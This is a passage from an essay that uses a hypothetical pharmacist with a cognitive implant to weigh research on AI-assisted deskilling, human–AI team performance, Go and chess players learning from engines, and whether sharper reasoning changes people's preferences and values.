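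This would matter to Ruth even if she always had her implant, because she would have to check its advice without its help. If instant answers made checking feel harder, she would check less often, even if she had lost none of her skill.

Some studies have followed people for longer. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it, and one by Barcaui that found lasting negative effects among undergraduates. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for maths problems retained less, and argues that calculators and search engines did not have this effect because they left the reasoning to the student. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that more senior students were not automatically more responsible users. It raises the possibility that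 people delegate work, become worse at it and then delegate more, but it did not measure any such decline in skill.

Students who never properly learn something are in a different position from a pharmacist who already knows it. The closest evidence on established skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who examined how doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after having worked with it. Shaw and Nave cite that study as a sign that experts can lose skill, but it was observational, and Liu and colleagues class it as correlational. There is good evidence that people try less hard just after losing an AI assistant and fairly good evidence that students learn less with one, but the evidence that competent adults lose skills they already have is weaker.

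### When the combination does better

In most of the experiments above, the assistant was designed to be wrong or to give complete answers on demand. A fairer test would compare people and AI systems working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decisions, while people and AI did relatively well together at creating content. Adding the AI system helped when people were better than it to begin with, but when the system was better, adding a person made the results worse.

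People who take an AI's advice can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would without it. Suppose Ruth alone picks the better option 70% of the time, the implant 90%, and the two together 85%. Ruth's improvement from 70% to 85% matters more to her as a user than the gap between 85% and 90%. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people did better with systems that explain their advice than with no support. The gains were larger in studies at higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

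The example weakens the case for Ruth continuing to judge for herself, because her contribution lowers the pair's accuracy by 5 points. If only accuracy mattered, she should stop interfering. She has a better reason to stay involved when she knows things the implant doesn't, as she does about her mother.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the discouraging average reflects the studies' design. They re-analysed all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. People in that position can't learn when to trust the system. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback.

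Berger and colleagues measured synergy in standard deviations, where zero means that the person and AI together did as well as the better of the two alone. When people got explanations from the AI system but no feedback, the estimate was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they got both, the estimate was +0.30, which suggests synergy but doesn't establish it, because the interval ran from −0.18 to +0.48 and so included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

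This is a problem for Erler and Müller's proposal that an AI adviser should justify every recommendation. Haag found that explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice. In the re-analysis, explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results than the person or the AI, whichever was better, achieved alone. Shaw and Nave's assistant also explained its wrong answers, and people mostly followed those answers. The implant's justifications may help Ruth only if she has some way to learn when to believe them.

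### Designs that keep people checking

An implant could withhold its advice until Ruth had given her own answer. She could then compare the two, and a disagreement would prompt her to look again. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people who answered first kept their own answer in about two thirds of disagreements with the network, but their later answers still drifted. Answering first may therefore protect the current decision but not later judgment. It does leave a record, though, and Glickman and Sharot could detect the drift only because they had people's first answers.

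Answering before seeing the implant's advice also takes effort. In the earlier example, a right choice was worth 50 points, and the implant reduced the effort of a full comparison from 15 points to 3. If Ruth had to make the full comparison herself before seeing the implant's, the two together would take 18 points of effort. Even if she were then always right, her net value would be 32, less than the 34 she gets from her quick rule of staying put. She could use the quick rule to answer first, which takes only 1 point of effort, but then she would have no considered judgment to compare with the implant's. For a decision worth 200 points, making both comparisons would be worthwhile if it raised her accuracy from 90% to 98%. So it would make sense for the implant to ask for her answer first when she is choosing a job or a house, but not when she is choosing which train to catch.

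AI systems could also give hints instead of answers. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a version of the assistant designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm, and people who used the assistant for hints in the second fractions experiment did well. But most people in that experiment used it to get answers, and a company that sold only hints would probably lose customers to one that sold answers. Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures can do much while AI systems still make it tempting to hand over the work. They want developers to train systems for users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction.

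People could also monitor themselves with *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire in which they report how often they verify an AI system's facts or turn to it before framing a problem themselves. This is easy to do, but their answers may be unreliable, because people in the dots experiment did not know which algorithm had influenced them. *PAUSE* partly addresses this with a question that tests whether the person can evaluate a claim.

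Feedback has the most promising evidence behind it, but it requires someone to know the right answer. Ruth's hospital could add a few prescriptions with known errors to the batch her implant had approved, then tell her which ones she had missed. This would take some of her time, and the hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. The hospital couldn't do the same for her decision about the new job, because no one knows which choice is right.

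## How Go and chess players changed after engines surpassed them

Unlike Ruth, who will never know for certain whether she chose the right job, a professional Go player can find out in seconds whether a move was good. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and a free program of the same kind followed in early 2017. These programs, called engines, are so much stronger than people that researchers can use them to grade the moves in human games, including games played before engines existed.

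Professionals study with engines but play tournaments without them. Their games therefore show how people decide on their own after long training with a stronger machine, which short experiments with AI assistants can't show.

### Better moves without the machine

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used an engine to estimate a player's chance of winning after his actual move and after the engine's preferred move. If the estimates were 47% and 50%, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse than the engine's. They also recorded whether each move was novel, meaning it had not appeared in earlier games. After superhuman engines arrived, players made significantly better decisions. Novel moves became more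 common and were more often good.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves by professionals, who made fewer and smaller errors and chose the engine's move more often. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of their moves had been fairly stable until the free engine appeared. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two points above where it started. That gain is substantial because a player makes dozens of such decisions in every game.

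Better coaching or stronger opponents might have produced some of this improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps to separate the causes. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the engines mattered, though a small group can improve somewhat without the change being statistically significant.

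Choi and colleagues found that players at all skill levels benefited from AI, but young players improved most. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that AI narrowed the differences in innate ability among professionals of the same age. If players can use engines to make up for less talent through study, engines may change who wins as well as how people play.

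These are the most encouraging results so far for the continuity position. The players kept their improvement without the engine, whereas people in the fractions experiments did worse once they lost their assistant. But professionals have a strong reason to learn from an engine instead of just asking it for answers, because they will soon have to play without it. Ruth would have her implant whenever she made a decision, so she would have much less reason to learn from it.

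### Copied openings and unfamiliar positions

On 23 May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, played his first game against AlphaGo. On the seventh move he placed a stone on the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner, and viewers in the commentary room gasped. Players usually left that point until later in the game, and according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), only AlphaGo was then known to risk it so early. DeepMind explains that the textbook early 3-3 invasion had long had a poor reputation because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, so it gained territory while giving the opponent less influence.

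Ke had clearly taken the idea from the machine, and many others did the same. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large set of professional games, found that players' agreement with engines grew most noticeably in the first 50 moves, which are the easiest to memorise. Choi and colleagues also found the largest improvement early in the game, though they note that uncertainty is also highest there.

A move that is new to the tournament records may still have been memorised from an engine, so the increase in novel moves doesn't show whether players were thinking for themselves. Shin and colleagues tested the role of memorisation and, according to Scientific American, concluded that it could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the extra novelty. Memorised sequences also run out quickly, since there are about 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves in Go.

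*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players improved by observing an engine's reasoning. An engine can show ratings for several possible moves and a likely continuation after each. A player can also try her own idea and see what refutes it. If an implant gave Ruth only the answer "stay," she would have no such reasoning to study.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They measured "strategic tension", or how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. For each position, an engine predicted who would end up controlling each point. The researchers then added a stone at a random empty point, recorded which predictions shifted together, and repeated this several times. They put the strengths of these links into a matrix,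 with more weight for neighbours. Their measure of tension was the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which rises when many parts of the board are strongly linked at once.

Tension was higher in professional Go games after 2016 than from 2000 to 2015, and it was close to the level in games between copies of the engine Leela Zero. Engines in computer tournaments play further from the previous move and closer to the edge, but professionals had not adopted these more superficial habits and had moved slightly the other way. This suggests that players had learned to leave more of the board unsettled, rather than simply learning where to put their stones.

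However, tension began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, which weakens the case for a machine influence. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but players were also meeting many more opponents over the internet. High tension is also not unique to strong engines, since beginners who fight over every stone produce even more of it, and so do random moves.

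A match between the Korean professional Shin Jinseo and the engine KataGo is a more direct but much smaller test of what the best player can do unaided. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes in *Go Lives* as roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Go professionals worked out for themselves what to take from the engines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract the lessons directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Their method had four steps:

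1. They searched the program's neural network for "concepts", patterns of internal activity that go with a particular kind of plan. For each concept they looked for the sparsest pattern that fitted, meaning one that used as little of the network as possible.
2. They tried to teach each concept to another AI system that did not have it, and kept those that helped it choose moves.
3. They discarded concepts that contained nothing beyond what human games already showed.
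4. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, who tried to solve some, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again.

All four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing on the edge of the board with a rook. AlphaZero retreated its queen to the back row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues say this was the only plan that kept its advantage. The grandmasters' comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, which often broke with traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn to treat only certain ideas as relevant in a given position, while AlphaZero has no such habits.

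Few people would play the queen's retreat, so it fails the prediction test, but it passes the reasons test because experts can follow the plan once they see it. People can therefore make sense of a decision even when it comes from a machine that learned without human examples.

This evidence is limited. The study had four players and no separate control group, so practice with the puzzles may explain some of the gain. People solving a puzzle also know there is something to find, which nobody tells them during a game. Schut and colleagues had also already removed the concepts they could not teach to another AI system. Their results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's chess concepts, but don't establish how many.

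### Taught by an engine or helped by one

A chess player who secretly consults an engine during a game is playing the machine's moves. Investigators can look for this by checking whether her moves match an engine's more closely than is plausible for someone with her rating, a number based on her past results. They need to leave out memorised openings and positions with only one sensible move, because nearly everyone matches the engine there.

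Suppose players with her rating choose the engine's top move in half of the remaining positions. Over 100 positions, an honest player would match it about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, and would reach 70 or more by luck only about once in 25,000 attempts. A score of 70 is therefore strong evidence against one suspect, but if a website checked 100,000 honest players, about four would be expected to score that high. Investigators can also compare the size of her errors with what is normal for her rating.

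Investigators notice a cheat because her moves are better than her record suggests she could find. A player who has learned from an engine will also match its moves more often, but she will win more games too, so her rating will rise. If she now matches the engine 55% of the time, investigators will compare her with others who do the same, and she won't stand out.

This method is poor at detecting help that is rare or constant. Someone who consulted the engine on three moves in a hundred would match its choices only one or two more times, far too few to notice. Someone who used it in every game would have a rating that already included its help. Ruth's implant would present the second problem, since it would have contributed to everything she had done since the operation.

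The pattern of errors might still reveal constant help. Cerioli and colleagues compared professionals with tournament engines in Go positions that either side could still win, counting a move as an error if it lost at least 3 points. The engines made errors on 2.1% of moves, and their rate stayed low throughout. The professionals made errors on 4.4%, with almost none in the first 40 moves but close to 15% towards the end. Fatigue or shortage of time may explain some of that rise, and the engines' late figures rest on fewer games because one side usually took a decisive lead early. Even so, professionals who have learned to play more complicated games still tire and make mistakes in them, as people do.

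At the hospital, Ruth's colleagues could look for something similar. If she used to miss more errors late in a long shift and now misses equally few at every hour, the implant is probably doing much of the checking. They could not learn anything this way from her decision about the new job, because a single choice has no pattern.

### Models of human choice

The prediction test needs a good model of what people would do unaided. For chess, researchers built Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels, including their mistakes. An ordinary engine is a poor substitute because it looks for the best move, even when a person would be unlikely to play it. Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments, applies the same approach more widely.

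Cognitive scientists disagree about whether Centaur's accuracy makes it a model of human thought. A system can use patterns in the data to predict people's answers without reasoning as they do. If it learned that most people in Ruth's position stay where they are, it could predict her choice without representing anything about her mother. That would be a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but a smaller one in a yardstick, which only has to give the right probabilities. For Ruth, it matters more that choices in psychology experiments usually have small stakes and are over in minutes, so a system that predicts them well might not do so for choices about careers and ageing parents.

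Even an accurate model of human play goes out of date, so the same choice can look alien or ordinary depending on when researchers collected the comparison data. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that in its second game against Lee, AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play its 37th move at 1 in 10,000. A model fitted to games from before 2016 would also have rated Ke's early 3-3 invasion as unlikely, though Ke was human and knew why he played it, whereas a model fitted to games from 2026 would rate the move as ordinary.

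Human players were already adopting some of the engines' moves on their own before 2016. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games, they found that the players' moves matched those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo's successor more and more often as the centuries passed. The matches then rose steeply from 2017, and the engines seem to have sped up the change.

### Whether everyone becomes more alike

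If many people learn from the same machine, each of them may become more original while the group becomes less varied. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) distinguish novelty (how far a work departs from earlier work) from diversity (how much the works in a group differ from one another). The first few players to copy an engine's opening are doing something new, but once everyone has copied it, the game may be less varied than before.

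Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He measured the diversity of the first two moves by the effective number of openings,

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of games that use each opening. If players use four openings equally often, the result is 4. If one opening accounts for 85% of games and three others for 5% each, it is about 1.8.

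By this measure, diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately after superhuman engines arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before. People can also reduce diversity without a machine. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the great players of the century, criticised a popular reply that had a respectable record, and professionals soon stopped playing it.

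But two moves are a small part of a game, and other studies have found less variety. Choi, Kang and colleagues conclude in *The dual edges of AI* (2025) that AI advanced knowledge in Go but reduced diversity. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that online chess players chose less diverse openings as they accumulated AI feedback, with a correlation of −0.59. Players seem to have specialised in the same directions.

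The evidence for convergence is more striking when people use AI to come up with ideas. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment that asked participants to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. No two unaided ideas overlapped, but 94% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Studies of short stories also found that AI improved individual work while making the stories more alike.

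In another experiment, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but ideas from different people were more alike with ChatGPT, so users had no way to notice. If Ruth's implant suggested five ways to tell her mother about the job, they might seem varied to her even if thousands of other people were hearing the same five.

Something similar may happen in science. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study in which AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied, as they moved towards fields with plenty of data. The range can narrow in this way even if no two scientists think alike, because AI tools handle some subjects better than others.

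Most of the idea experiments pooled the work of people who never saw one another's answers, and Youngblood and colleagues argue that these experiments provide little evidence about how a culture develops. In groups that pass solutions on, machines sometimes add variety. One experiment placed three AI agents among the first generation of problem-solvers. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 person in 600 had found alone, and it survived through four later, all-human generations. A machine adviser seems most likely to widen people's choices when it contributes something they would rarely have found, and to narrow them when it gives everyone its most probable answer.

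### When the goal stays fixed

Go players still want to win, just as they did in 2015. A professional who plays an invasion that her teacher would have called greedy has changed her mind about what works, and the result of the game gives her some evidence that she was right to. Because the engine is also designed to win, she can accept its judgment of a move without adopting anyone else's idea of what the game is for.

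An implant that advised Ruth would first need to work out what counts as winning for her. If she came to care less about living near her mother, her choices might change as noticeably as professional Go openings did after 2016. But no engine could judge whether her new choices were better, because her goal would have changed too.

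## Whether sharper reasoning changes what people want

Ruth has no set of rules that determines her goals, as a Go player does. According to the continuity position, an implant that only improved her reasoning would not change her values or her sense of right and wrong.

### A shorter journey to work

Suppose Ruth believes that the new job would mean an hour's travel each way, which accounts for 3 of the 4 points she counts against the upheaval. Her implant finds a tram that takes ten minutes. At the same rate of 3 points an hour, ten minutes counts for half a point, so the total for the new job rises from −2 to +0.5, and she accepts the job.

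She now prefers the other job, but what she wants from a job hasn't changed. She dislikes commuting as much as she did before. If a friend had asked her a week earlier whether she would take the job if the commute were ten minutes, she would have said yes.

Ruth's preference for staying was belief-dependent because it rested on what she thought the new job would involve. A fundamental value is something she wants for its own sake, such as her mother not being lonely, and no fact about trams gives her a reason to drop it. Better reasoning can correct what she expects from each job, but her values change only if she gives the same expected result a different number of points.

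It can be hard to tell the two apart, because the points may rest on further beliefs. Perhaps Ruth dislikes travelling only because she thinks it would leave her too tired to read in the evening. If she found that she could read on the tram, the 3 points an hour would shrink too, and her seemingly basic dislike would turn out to depend on a belief.

Reasoning can also reveal a conflict between things Ruth already thinks. She feels it would be wrong to leave her mother, but when a colleague left an elderly father to work abroad, she told him he had done nothing wrong. If the implant pointed this out, she might decide that she had been too easy on him or was being too hard on herself. To be consistent, she would have to give up one of the judgments or find a difference between the cases, but any of these would make her consistent. This seems the most plausible way for better reasoning alone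 to change a moral judgment.

### Ability, risk and patience

If people's values depended on how well they reason, we might expect better reasoners to want different things. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, tested this with a representative sample of about 1,000 German adults. Participants took two 90-second cognitive tests, matching symbols to digits and naming as many animals as they could. About half then chose between a lottery, with an even chance of €300 or nothing, and a sure payment that rose from nothing to €190 in steps of €10. The others chose between €100 now and a larger sum in a year. One participant in seven received real money.

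People with higher ability scores took more risks and were more willing to wait. Ability had a correlation of −0.233 with risk aversion and −0.124 with impatience. On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher held out for a sure payment about €12.50 larger before giving up the lottery, and accepted a rate of return about 15% lower for waiting a year. Both relationships remained after adjusting for education and income. But they are small, since ability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's ranking on risk aversion and less than 2% for impatience.

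Later work suggests that the link between cognitive ability and risk aversion is even weaker. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.02. They think many of the reported links come from participants' mistakes that researchers took for preferences.

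The German lottery shows how this could happen. Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the lottery in about three quarters of the rows. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would choose it in half of them, so they would look cautious without having any attitude to risk.

Occasional mistakes would have a similar effect. The interviewers read out the rows in order and stopped once a participant preferred the sure payment. Suppose someone truly prefers the lottery until the sure payment passes €80, but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time once the payment is above zero. She has eight chances to give up the lottery too soon, and will do so about a third of the time, but she will give it up too late only about 3% of the time. On average she would switch about 1.6 rows early, which is more than the 1.25 rows associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in ability.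 The interviewers asked participants whether they would also prefer every higher payment, but nobody took a choice back. Dohmen and colleagues ruled out confusion about the payments as an explanation, though people who understand the rules can still make mistakes.

Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues checked whether task design affected the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion. In tasks where random answers look cautious, the correlation averaged −0.10, so less able people seemed more risk-averse. The average was 0.01 in tasks where random answers look bold and 0.02 in balanced tasks. In one experiment they review, people with lower scores looked cautious on a list tilted towards caution and bold on a list tilted the other way.

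They explain why the German lottery task makes random answers look cautious, but in their table of studies they class it as one that makes such answers look bold. This one wrong entry among 62 is unlikely to change the average much. They also discuss another meta-analysis, which covered more kinds of task and still found a small link between ability and risk-taking when people could only gain.

Mistakes can distort measurements of risk aversion. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring mistakes on one commonly used task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%.

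Something similar may be true of patience. People typically demand a high rate of return for a short wait and a much lower one for a long wait, which economists have often attributed to a special liking for the present. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. Part of what looks like impatience may therefore be difficulty with the calculations. In a study of 107 adults in Tbilisi, Bortolotti, Meyer and colleagues (2021) also found that the link between ability and patience was weaker when the same people chose for real money. They suggest that people thought harder when money was at stake. If so, at least part of the link reflects how much effort people put into the choice rather than what they want.

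An implant that did Ruth's calculations might therefore make her look more patient and a little bolder, even if she cared about the future and about losses as much as before. It might also make her easier to persuade. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that people who worry about choosing wrongly are twice as likely as others to take an expert's advice to wait. If Ruth took such advice from the implant, it would be hard to tell whether the implant had corrected an error or replaced her view of how much the future should count.

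### Raising one person's ability

Even a perfectly measured correlation between people would not show what happens when one person's ability rises. Patient children may study harder and so do better on tests later. Families may pass on both ability and attitudes to money. An able person of fifty has also had decades of plans that tended to work out, and may have learned from them that waiting is worthwhile, but Ruth would gain the ability without that experience.

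Dohmen and colleagues treat their results as correlations, not proof of cause, although they think their tests come closer than exam scores to measuring innate ability. They also cite experiments in which researchers made thinking harder. In one, people who had to keep a seven-digit number in mind were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack over a healthy one. They probably valued their health as much as before but had less attention available to act on it.

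Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro, in *Cognitive Ability and Anomalous Preferences*, found that Chilean high-school students with higher test scores were less often averse to small risks or impatient over short periods. Two laboratory interventions provided what they call suggestive evidence that mental resources affect "expressed preferences". These are the preferences people show in their choices, which can change because their values change or because their mistakes do.

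In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) trained people in approximate arithmetic, and the participants' judgments of risk became more consistent. This is what we would expect if better reasoning reduced mistakes without changing values. But practicing arithmetic is a small change compared with the implants that companies hope to sell, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of a large gain in ability.

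### Better arguments for the same side

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a sharper Ruth would also be fairer to views she doesn't hold. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews studies of people's tendency to judge evidence in favour of what they already think, and concludes that this tendency has very little to do with intelligence.

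In one experiment, researchers told American students about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When the car was German, 78.4% wanted to ban it from American roads, but when it was American, 51.4% wanted to ban it from German roads. Students above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it. The same was true when students rated arguments about abortion, so the finding extends to moral questions. University students vary less in intelligence than the public does, which may hide a weak relationship between intelligence and bias, but several of the correlations were almost zero.

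Intelligence did help when people were told to set their opinions aside, as in a logic puzzle with a false premise. More intelligent people seem better at ignoring their own views when they know they should, but no better at noticing when they need to.

Stanovich and colleagues describe an earlier finding that gives more reason to worry about an implant that supplies arguments. More intelligent people produced more arguments overall, but intelligence made much less difference to the number against their own position. Suppose Ruth is leaning towards the new job and can think of four reasons to go and two to stay. With a sharper mind, she might think of eight reasons to go and three to stay. The share in favour of going would rise from 67% to 73%, so if she went by the count, she would lean further towards the job without having learned anything new about it.

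Some psychologists have claimed that better reasoning makes bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave people a table of results that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures for gun control. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime, but crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%).

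Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of numbers. When the table was presented as results for a skin-rash treatment, people who were good with numbers interpreted it more accurately. When the same numbers were about a gun ban, people divided along political lines, and the most numerate divided most. The researchers suggested that numerate people used their skill selectively, working through the table only when their first impression was unwelcome.

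The finding has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that one independent team had replicated it, six had failed to, and three had found mixed results. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether one of the failed attempts was a convincing replication. The original researchers suggested that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original sample, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable.

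People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome (0.111 against 0.110 in the fitted model). On gun control, the gain in accuracy from a welcome answer was smaller among more numerate people. It was about 19 points for people below the median in numeracy and about 2 points for those above it, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

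An implant that improved Ruth's reasoning would probably not make her more partisan, but it might not make her less partisan either. She would be right more often about facts whether or not she liked them, but she would still do somewhat better with the ones she liked. This comparison works only for questions with a correct answer. If Ruth asked whether it was selfish to leave her mother, she could use all her extra skill to defend the answer she preferred.

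How she used the implant would matter a good deal. If she asked "Why would Mum be fine without me?", it would supply eight good reasons, and her belief might harden without her testing it. She would have selected the reasons herself by asking for only one side, so even an implant with no bias of its own could leave her more confident in a mistake. If the implant instead prompted her to make the best case for staying before it showed her any case for going, it would be giving her the kind of instruction under which intelligence seems to help.

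### Drugs that made people try harder

Studies of stimulant drugs test this more directly, because they change the same people's thinking from one session to the next. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 three drugs that students and employees use as "smart drugs": 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine and 200 mg of modafinil. Each participant took each drug, and a placebo, in separate sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which one a participant had taken.

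In each session, participants tried eight "knapsack" problems twice. They had to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag could hold. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and there are three items: a 6 kg item worth £9 and two 5 kg items worth £7 and £6. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, which are worth £13 together. The obvious method, starting with the item worth the most per kilogram, yields only £9 because neither of the other items then fits. Larger problems have so many combinations that people need a systematic approach.

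The drugs made people work harder. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in or out of the bag. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant.

The extra work didn't improve the results. Participants found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, and the average value of their bags fell slightly but significantly on the drugs. Each move also added less value, and the drop was as large as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full bag people put together was more random on the drugs, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

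The averages don't show that people whose moves were more productive than average with the placebo tended to be below average with a drug, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Scores on standard tests of memory and reaction time didn't predict who would do worse on a drug. If an implant had similar effects, Ruth could not rely on the average customer's results to predict her own, and since she is already good at careful checking, she might be among those it would harm most.

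The researchers had set the participants' goal, so it stayed the same throughout. But someone who saw only the bags might have concluded that people on the drugs cared less about value, when they were trying harder to get it.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether a device could improve reasoning and change nothing else. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs raised the reward people felt and made effort seem less burdensome, while making that effort less effective. How worthwhile a task feels is close to a preference. Someone who took such a drug every day might come to enjoy long hours at work without learning anything new about their value. Dopamine medication for Parkinson's disease is a more extreme example, since it can make patients less sensitive to losses.

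Claims about what enhancers do for thinking need similar care. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their actions. Electrical stimulation can involve a trade-off. In an experiment described in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, weak current over one part of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made it less automatic once learned, and current over another part did the reverse. If Ruth's implant sharpened her deliberate comparisons but made her quick reactions somewhat worse, she might come to rely on considerations she could list.

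### What would move on Ruth's list

The 6 points for pay on Ruth's list would be among the easiest to change. She wants the money mainly for what it buys, so an implant that worked out rents in the new city might lower her score for pay to 2. The 4 points against the upheaval depend on her forecasts of the journey and of how miserable she would be, and better reasoning could change both forecasts. There is strong reason to expect such changes, because these preferences depend on beliefs she could check.

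Ruth would probably make fewer mistakes in risky choices but keep much the same general attitude to risk. The meta-analysis supports this fairly well, though it compares different people rather than the same people over time. Her patience is harder to predict from the evidence, because mistakes seem to explain only part of how people discount the future, and some of the rest may be a real preference that better reasoning would not change. Her political and moral convictions would probably stay the same unless she discovered a conflict between them, but the evidence for this comes from studies of people whose abilities had differed all their lives.

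The 9 points for the distance from her mother reflect partly a belief and partly a fundamental value. If Ruth learned that a direct train would let her visit every weekend, the 9 might fall to 6. The remaining points reflect how much she cares about her mother, and nothing in these studies suggests that better reasoning makes people care less about someone. But none of the studies measured such attachments before and after a large gain in ability, so the evidence is weakest for the value that matters most to her.

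## Who can judge whether judgment has stayed the same

Suppose researchers did measure Ruth's attachment to her mother before the operation and again a year after it. At first, the distance from her mother counted 9 points against the new job. A year later it counts 4, although her mother's health and the train times haven't changed. This raises the job's total from −2 to +3, and Ruth accepts the job.

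People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether Ruth's judgment had stayed the same. Ruth might say she has stopped using her mother as an excuse. Her aunt might say the implant has made her cold, and the Ruth who signed the consent form might have agreed. Further measurements wouldn't settle the argument, because Ruth and her aunt are applying different standards.

### Choosing before you know

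Continuity of judgment and the endorsement test both depend on the earlier Ruth's views, so she seems the natural judge. But she has to give her verdict before she has lived with an implant.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't properly value some choices in advance. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which no description could have taught her, and also changes what she fundamentally cares about. The main real-life example is having a first child. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's 2014 book, a person's friends have all become vampires and love it, but they say she can't understand the life until she joins them. Paul thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

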